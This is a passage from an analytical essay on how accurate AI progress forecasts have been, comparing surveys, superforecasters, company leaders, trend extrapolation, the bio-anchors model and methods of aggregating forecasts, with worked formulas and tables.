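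The wording of a question affects forecasts even more than a year of news does. In all three surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every job was more than 60 years after the date for every task, although a system that could do every task could presumably do every job. The question about jobs follows others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking about real occupations may make people more cautious. They also suggest that respondents may have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, despite an instruction to consider only what is feasible.

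Even with the same definition, respondents who named a year saw a 50% chance of AI that can do every task within 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for set periods implied 34 years. Levermore scored only the named years, because the shortest set period, ten years, had not yet ended. For many tasks, the probabilities for set periods implied later dates, so the respondents who gave them would probably have scored worse.

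AI Impacts itself says that policymakers should treat the survey's dates as rough estimates. The dates are better evidence of what researchers believe, and of how unsettled those beliefs are, than of when the predicted events will happen.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The researchers' clearest failure was their forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this kind, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks. They expected AI to install the electrical wiring in a new house ten years sooner.

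The forecasts were no more accurate a year later. The median respondent in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Other forecasters expected it earlier, but few expected it soon. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024) drew only 17 forecasters, whose median was December 2035. The question also had strict conditions, requiring the AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

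LEAP's question was easier, because it also counted AI that "substantially" assisted in a solution. LEAP (2025) collected answers from 277 experts between August 18 and September 15, 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, which implies no more than 60% by 2030. The obvious base rate was little help, because mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, as the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out when discussing the question with a superforecaster.

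Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members, put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted a solution. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

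On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians did not know whether their solutions always stay well behaved or can "blow up", with a quantity such as velocity becoming infinite. OpenAI's system, which at one point ran 10,000 AI agents on different parts of the problem, proved that solutions can blow up. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs and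 confirmed it the next day.

In December 2024, the median researcher expected the milestone to take about 30 years, but it took 21 months. The survey counts a task as feasible up to a year before a lab achieves it, which makes the error slightly larger. By that definition, AI had arguably reached the milestone by September 2025, while LEAP's experts were still answering. Todd's 7% forecast has a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of −2.66, far worse than a 50% forecast would have scored.

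It isn't clear that people inside the companies knew much more. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*, reports that OpenAI first tried the problem about a week before its announcement, after hearing rumours that Anthropic was close. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on it for most of a year with little progress until mid-August, when newer models helped them advance quickly. The most important inside information on this question emerged only weeks before the announcement, so someone with full access to either company in the spring of 2026 would have seen strong models, but no proof and perhaps no serious attempt at one.

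### Company leaders and their deadlines

Company leaders have usually erred the other way. According to Todd, they were slightly too optimistic in the 18 months to October 2026, and what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. If so, their forecasts would be useful to anyone who multiplied the stated wait by between one and three.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the forecast that best tests the case for insiders. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest, and that it might be writing essentially all code within a year. The September deadline passed, and critics counted the forecast as a failure.

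Anthropic then reported in a securities filing, which Infobae covered in October 2026, that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September. At Anthropic, Amodei's forecast had come true within 18 months, the upper end of Todd's range. But Amodei had spoken about code in general, and Anthropic is an unusual place to measure it because its engineers build the tool, can use it freely and have good reason to try it first. The 18 months ended in September 2026, and the average software team had probably not caught up with Anthropic by then.

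The share of code that AI writes is also an awkward measure of progress. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt notes that Claude was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff kept, yet they reported working only 20 to 40% faster. A forecast about the share of code can therefore come true before the speedup people expected from it.

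Leaders look worse when forecasts are graded only as hits or misses. By early September 2026, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five prominent predictions. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true on time. The misses included Amodei's forecast about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and its pass-or-fail grades treat a forecast that was a year late like one that will never come true. Given these limits, its results are compatible with Todd's.

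The fourth miss shows a weakness in the rule, which tolerates large errors in long forecasts. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who was then working part-time at Google, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Multiplying by three would extend that deadline from 2021 to 2031, so the forecast could come true ten years late and still satisfy the rule. Todd chose his range after seeing the outcomes from a short period of fast progress, and he framed it around forecasts of about six months. Some evidence suggests that the rule works for forecasts of that length, but it is too early to test it on the longer forecasts that leaders made in the same period.

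### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks.

Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance. He first complained that it was hard to check, because Anthropic hadn't given a probability and, apart from Amodei's remarks about code, had made no forecasts for the months in between. So he proposed his own test, under which the forecast fails if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do both AI research and development with virtually no human help and most other work that people can do remotely.

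He then worked backwards to see what would have to happen first. AI would need to make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost three times by June and five times by September, and to take over their work entirely by December. Measured trends pointed to much slower progress. METR's time horizon had been growing exponentially, and the trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would manage three-hour tasks 80% of the time, far short of replacing an engineer.

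Greenblatt also considered the ways in which progress could beat the trend:

- **AI speeds up AI research.** He expected this eventually, but thought that a large effect required much more capable systems than were likely by 2026.
- **The trend itself steepens.** It would have to bend sharply within the next two doublings, which he considered possible but too convenient.
- **Someone finds a breakthrough.** Breakthroughs large enough to break the trend seemed to come about once a decade in AI, and the existing trend already included the smaller ones.

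He was more sympathetic to a less formal argument. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do any software engineering on its own, and now it was fairly good at it, so another 18 months might be enough to automate the job.

Events have weakened his case. Todd reports that AI reached the three-hour mark in April 2026, about eight months ahead of the trend. More seriously, AI appears to have sped up research substantially sooner than he expected. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its estimates on November 5, 2026. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. On those figures,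 AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

The forecasters behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, moved their forecasts earlier within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, some time in 2027 a company will have AIs so good at research that it would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AIs. Even the most bullish forecaster in the group had previously given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

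That brings well-informed outsiders much closer to Anthropic's position, and 6% now looks too low. But the forecast hasn't come true, and Anthropic's definition requires more than excellence at AI research because it covers most scientific disciplines. If the idea behind Todd's rule held over this length of time, powerful AI could arrive as late as March 2031 and Anthropic would still have been roughly right.

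### Inside information and commercial interest

AI company leaders have a financial incentive to forecast fast progress. In September 2026 Kahn reported that Anthropic's planned share offering might raise around $100 billion. Investors who expect powerful AI within months will pay more for the shares. Rivalry adds to this incentive. Kahn describes OpenAI spending at least $2 million on computing, and by other estimates more than ten times as much, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem before Anthropic could claim it. The mathematician Terence Tao complained that AI companies were using such problems as marketing.

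A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast worthless if the exaggeration is fairly steady. A source that is reliably one to three times too early is more useful than one that is 30 years too late on one question and about right on the next. But company leaders' accuracy is hard to judge because people remember their most striking statements, and the leaders choose what to predict and how vaguely to put it. No survey has asked them the same questions as everyone else, with the same deadlines and stated probabilities.

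Insiders also have some control over the outcomes they forecast. Amodei could decide how quickly Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude, and OpenAI could choose to spend millions of dollars on a single theorem. A chief executive's forecast about the company's own work is partly a plan, which makes it more reliable than the same person's forecast about employment or other people's software. The securities filing deserves more trust than an interview because it describes what has already happened and because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors.

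Outsiders can go wrong by relying on insiders' confidence. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage scored his own predictions for 2017 in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) and got a Brier score of 0.22. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on conversations with a few bullish experts. This is one person's record over one year, but it suggests that knowing a field helps a forecaster more than talking to optimistic experts in it.

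METR's investigation is the best evidence that inside access matters. Anthropic's models had been improving faster for about a year before METR published its estimate, and people with access to the company's internal scores could have noticed while outside forecasters were still using older trends. METR doesn't sell the models, so its estimate is less open to suspicion than a chief executive's. But readers have to take METR's conclusion that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration on trust, because the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence.

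## The case for extrapolating trends and building models

A third view is that the method matters more than the person using it. On this view, anyone who plots past results on the right scale and extends the line should beat an expert who judges how hard the next task seems. The data are mostly public and the arithmetic takes a few minutes. Individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

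One trend may be enough to predict a benchmark score. For events that nobody has measured yet, such as AI that transforms the economy, forecasters combine several trends in an explicit model.

### Why percentage points mislead

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. Progress looks slow while nearly every problem is too hard, then fast, then slow again when only the hardest problems remain. Scores can't rise in a straight line for long, because they start near 0% and stop at 100%.

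Someone who thinks in percentage points will dismiss a rise in an AI's score from 2% to 4%, even though the AI now solves twice as many problems. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

Log-odds make the idea precise. If an AI system solves a fraction *p* of the problems, its odds are the number it solves for each one it fails, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

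*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

To turn log-odds back into a score:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

| Score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| 4% | 0.04 | −3.18 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 96% | 24 | 3.18 |
| 98% | 49 | 3.89 |

On the log-odds scale, the step from 2% to 4% is 0.71 and the step from 10% to 20% is 0.81, so Todd's rule is nearly right for low scores. It fails for high scores, since a score of 60% can't double. The step from 96% to 98% is exactly as large as the step from 2% to 4%, because halving the failure rate counts as much as doubling the success rate.

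There is also a reason to expect log-odds to rise steadily. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Taking the log-odds of both sides leaves:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *α*(*C* − *D*)

If capability grows by the same amount each year, the log-odds of each benchmark score will also rise at a constant rate, but the rate will differ between benchmarks. Scores rise quickly on a benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard, once AI reaches that level, so its *α* is large. A benchmark with a wide mix of easy and hard problems has a small *α* because scores on it rise gradually.

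Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The steady rise is a finding rather than an assumption, because the researchers gave the equation no dates.

### FrontierMath on two scales

The best score on FrontierMath was about 2% in late 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026. The table shows where a straight line through the first two scores, treated as a year apart, would be nine months later on each scale.

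| | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2% | −3.89 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.38 |
| Change over the year | +38.7 | +3.52 |
| Change over nine more months | +29.0 | +2.64 |
| Forecast for September 2026 | 70% | 2.26, or 91% |
| Result | 94% | 2.75 |

The log-odds line is off by 3 percentage points and the ordinary line by 24. In August 2025 Todd forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

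This comparison benefits from hindsight. A line can be drawn through any two points on any scale, and the forecasts here depend almost entirely on the first point. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 24%. If we start from that score instead of the 2% from a few weeks earlier, the log-odds line gives 55% for September 2026 and the ordinary line gives 53%, both far too low.

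OpenAI's 24% and Epoch AI's 40.7% also come from different evaluations, and the benchmark later changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes an update on June 12, 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so part of the later rise may reflect better questions rather than better AI. In the spring of 2026, before the update, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The ordinary line was then at about 50% and the log-odds line at around 60%, so the ordinary line was more accurate until the questions changed.

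By contrast, the median respondent in the AI Digest survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software problems, by the end of 2025, and the result was 80.9%. Some respondents had reasoned from the S-shaped curve, noting that o3 had already reached about 72% and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb.

A forecast can correctly assume that scores follow a logistic curve but get the slope wrong. Log-odds on FrontierMath rose by 3.5 that year. On SWE-bench Verified they rose by 1.2 from the 55% that the survey first listed, or by only 0.5 from o3's score. Adding 3.5 to the log-odds of 55% would have produced a forecast of 98%, which is less accurate than the survey's median. Each benchmark needs its own slope, and estimating one takes several past scores, which a new benchmark doesn't have.

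The maximum score may also be below 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. If so, a perfect system might score only 90 to 95%, and the formula should use that ceiling in place of 1. Epoch AI doubts that this explains the result, because the models it had tested solved 87% of the problems between them.

Estimates of a ceiling on AI performance can quickly go out of date. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* carefully described the AI systems of the time but was a poor guide to the next year's. Epoch ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. It solved 29% of them in one attempt and 46% in at least one of the 32, and each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before. All the models together had solved 57%.

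### Which trend to continue

Time horizon has no maximum, so forecasters can plot the logarithm of task length instead of log-odds. A straight line on that graph means a constant doubling time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that such a line fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth did, and better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But growth appeared to speed up in 2024, so forecasters could extrapolate either the full trend or the faster recent one.

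Ajeya Cotra, who has studied AI timelines for years and now works at METR, published her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence on January 14 of that year. The longest time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed tasks of that length half the time. At the long-run rate of a little under two doublings a year, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent trend might be faster, Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

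Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Her first forecast implied a doubling about every five months, and the second implied one in less than three. That is a large change after one new model, and the measurement was weak. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of METR's software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. But Cotra also had other evidence, such as AI agents that had written a web browser and a compiler. The 80% time horizon passed three hours in April, well ahead of the old trend, which suggests she was right to revise upwards.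 Nobody may ever be able to score either forecast, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Forecasters can also apply judgment after extrapolating, as Cotra did in her January forecast for FrontierMath. She used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues. The index stood at 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so another year of growth would bring it to about 169, which corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath. She lowered this to about 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top. But the S-shaped curve behind the 85% already allows for slower gains at high scores, so she was arguably counting the slowdown twice. The lower figure might still have been sensible for the original benchmark, because many of its problems were faulty.

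In early 2025, Todd also couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the slower and faster trends. Progress stayed on the faster trend. A midpoint forecast limits the worst possible error, but it is sure to be somewhat wrong if either trend continues. A range covering both trends would have expressed his uncertainty better than a single number.

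A small change in the chosen rate can move a distant date a long way. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Together with some other changes, this moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

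New measurements were the main reason, but Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The forecaster still matters because two people can accept the same graph and disagree about which point on it counts as success.

### When trends end

A trend lasts only as long as whatever is driving it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that time horizons and the computing power used in training both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the two growth rates are proportional, so if companies slow their purchases of computing power, time horizons will also grow more slowly. The model assumes that AI won't improve its own software fast enough to make up the difference.

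Many growth curves flatten, but knowing that a curve must flatten eventually doesn't tell a forecaster when it will. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to its time horizons because it has seen no sign of slowing and because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings.

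Some critics reject this kind of forecasting altogether. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes two of them, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who call it "misguided" to predict the capacities of future AI from METR's graph. They object partly to how METR made the graph. If they are right, someone could forecast the next time horizon perfectly and still know little about what AI can do outside METR's tasks.

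### What forecasters wrote

A few dozen respondents to the AI Digest survey explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI's review of these explanations gives some direct evidence about method. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, the best score at the time was 35%, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Many of those who gave explanations stressed how hard the tasks were without saying how they got from this to a number, and didn't extrapolate from past scores. They also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people.

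Judging by difficulty can also lead forecasters to overestimate progress. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and thought 75% a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were labelled undergraduate level and half graduate level, so the reviewer reasoned that an AI that could handle graduate mathematics would solve three quarters of them. The result was 40.7%. The labels were a poor guide to how hard the problems would be for AI, partly because it could sometimes guess an answer without a full solution.

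RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems, scores an AI's work at 0 if it doesn't improve on the starting code and 1 if it matches a human expert. The survey's background information implied a maximum average score of about 1.82, but some people forecast higher scores, apparently without checking. Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement, and the actual score was 1.13. This is only weak evidence for extrapolation, because the reviewer grouped people by their answers and different people's extrapolations gave different numbers.

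Respondents also overreacted slightly to o3. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3's announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. They were wise not to extrapolate from the jump alone, since a second jump of the same size in log-odds would have taken the score to 83%.

People who did extrapolate still underestimated company revenue. Many assumed that it would double or triple in a year, and Cotra assumed it would triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure, which lowered their forecasts further. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports a similar mistake about the price of computation. Some XPT participants used such old data that they forecast future prices higher than prices at the time.

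### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, while working at the funder Open Philanthropy, Cotra published the best-known model of this kind. It estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the world economy.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the basic idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers with the human brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s.

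Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. She used six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. One was the computation that a brain performs during a human lifetime, and another was all the computation that animal brains have performed during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a probability distribution. She then forecast "effective" computation:

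Effective computation = money spent × computation per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

Transformative AI becomes affordable when this product reaches the amount required. The anchors attracted the most ridicule but affected the forecast less than critics expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized system able to do tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the forecast date.

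Cotra's forecasts for two of the three growth inputs, spending and computation per dollar, were close to what happened, according to Astral Codex Ten. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, though she became less confident of this in 2022, and she expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. The superforecasters in the XPT, who answered related questions two years later, expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost only $35 million, but a more expensive one had already taken place by 2023.

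Cotra's estimate of the third input, algorithmic progress, was far too low. She assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, an efficiency gain of about 30% a year. The actual gain was about 200% a year, which halves the computation needed every seven to eight months.

Cotra's main source was a study of how much computation successive image-recognition systems needed to match AlexNet, a leading system of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be easier on a narrow task with a clear score than on something as broad as transformative AI. Without that adjustment, her figure would have been about 68% a year, still too low but closer. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

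Later research suggests why the AlexNet comparison was misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the benefit of better algorithms depends on scale. For very small language models, all the tested innovations combined cut the computation needed by a factor of about 8, but at the scale of 2023 the estimated factor was about 3,360. Measuring progress by the computation needed to match a small, old system therefore misses most of the gain at the frontier.

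### How one input moved the date

We can see the effect of this mistake by assuming constant growth, so that the waiting time is the logarithm of the required increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Astral Codex Ten puts the required increase at about a trillionfold. It gives expected growth in effective computation as 3.6-fold a year and actual growth as 10.7-fold. Changing only the algorithmic gain, from 30% to 200%, raises the expected figure to about 8.3-fold.

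| Growth in effective computation | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year, as expected | 21.6 |
| 8.3-fold, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 13.1 |
| 10.7-fold, as measured | 11.7 |

So one input accounts for more than eight of the ten years' difference. Cotra's full model gave a later date than this arithmetic, about 2050, partly because it allowed spending growth to slow.

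Other people's inputs moved the date in Cotra's model even further. Hadshar used the XPT superforecasters' answers, and Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research used his own in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*.

| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
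| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | Not listed |
| Computation needed halves every | 1.6 years | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Median date | About 2090 | About 2050 | About 2036 |

Hobbhahn also changed the weights on the anchors, so faster algorithmic progress explains only part of his earlier date. The superforecasters' figure for algorithmic progress looks better than Cotra's, but they were answering a narrower question about image recognition. Their low spending forecast contributed most to delaying the date to 2090.

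Their inputs also imply about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they gave 3.75%. They may have rejected the model's assumptions about how much computation transformative AI requires. An explicit model at least shows where people disagree, which you can't see from forecast dates alone.

The model was also overconfident. It assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Hobbhahn criticized it for using fixed values for the most important growth rates instead of ranges that could change over time. A range for algorithmic progress would have shown how much the forecast depended on a number that Cotra had barely researched.

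Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole approach. He expected researchers to discover a new method before the existing one paid off, so he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Astral Codex Ten argues that no such method has appeared but that his conclusion was closer than Cotra's. He got the direction right without a model, but his reasoning gave no rate of progress that anyone could check along the way.

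Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the 2050 forecast can't be scored yet. The case against it rests on the corrected inputs and newer forecasts. John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model and got 2030. But he also raised the estimate of how much AI research existing systems could automate, so better growth figures explain only part of the change.

Newer models still depend heavily on a few uncertain inputs. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers as alternatives to the time horizon for predicting when an automated coder will arrive. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for each.

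The simplest version of the programming method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold speedup in an April survey, and starting from that figure would move the date up to September 2027. Starting from a speedup of 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study whose results METR thinks were too low, would delay it until the spring of 2030.

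## The case for combining many forecasts

Someone unsure whether to trust superforecasters, AI researchers or trend lines could average them all. Supporters argue that nobody knows in advance who will be right, and that the best record so far may be partly luck. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, taking the median of participants' forecasts in the XPT improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the top sixth.

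### Why averaging works

Suppose three people give an event chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. Their mean forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The difference, 0.06, is exactly the variance of the three forecasts, and the same rule holds for any group and either outcome:

Squared error of the mean forecast = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts

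Unless everyone agrees, the mean forecast therefore beats the members' average score. It doesn't always beat the best member, and here the person who said 80% scored much better than the mean.

The size of the gain depends on how far people make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of *n* forecasters has the same average error *b*, that their errors vary around it with standard deviation *σ*, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the summed errors is *nσ*² plus *ρσ*² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of people. Dividing by *n*² gives:

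Variance of the average error = *σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

Expected squared error = *b*² + *σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

Only the part divided by *n* shrinks as more people join. The table shows the typical error of the average, in percentage points, if each person's typical error is 20 points and there is no bias.

| Forecasters | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
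| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 15.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 11.0 | 15.5 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred people are worth only about three independent ones.

Averaging does not change the shared bias *b*. Adding more forecasters like those in Steinhardt's contest would have produced a steadier estimate for MATH, but it would still have been far too low.

Recruiting different kinds of people might have made the combined forecast more accurate. AI researchers have mostly expected progress later than it came, and company leaders have mostly expected it sooner, so averaging the two groups should cancel part of the error. The average would have to give each group a fixed share of the weight, because a dozen chief executives would barely affect the result in a pool with thousands of researchers.

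### Ways to combine forecasts

The choice of average matters most when people disagree widely. If three people forecast 2%, 10% and 60%, the mean is 24% and the median is 10%. Averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 13%.

Jaime Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared these methods on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives their Brier scores.

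| Method | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than switching to a better average.

The median is most useful for a mixed crowd, because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are. On ForecastBench questions, where lower scores are better, the public's median scored 0.145 and its mean 0.159, while the two hardly differed for superforecasters (0.111 and 0.112). These figures come from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper about an AI forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater.

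Organisers can also give more weight to people with good records, or drop everyone else. Using a smaller group reduces accuracy only slightly if people's errors are correlated. In the table of typical errors, cutting the group from 100 people to 10 at a correlation of 0.3 raises the error from 11.1 to 12.2 points. Choosing ten people whose individual errors are 9% smaller would make up the difference.

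Selecting which forecasters to combine can matter a lot. In Metaculus' summer 2026 contest for AI programs that make forecasts, or bots, a team of the ten best bots scored almost the same as a team of professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). But selecting people by their past accuracy on politics and economics could make forecasts of AI progress less accurate if good general forecasters share a tendency to underestimate that progress.

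### Markets, polls and teams

In a prediction market, people who feel more certain can stake more money. In theory, markets should be more accurate than other ways of combining forecasts, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and other members of the Good Judgment Project, reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned them either to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a "prediction poll", working alone or in teams. They ranked traders by earnings and everyone else by Brier score.

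Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls in both seasons. But the team forecasts beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and recalibrated the result. Teams had up to 15 members, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*. Superforecasters can't explain the result, because the researchers left them out of this comparison, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

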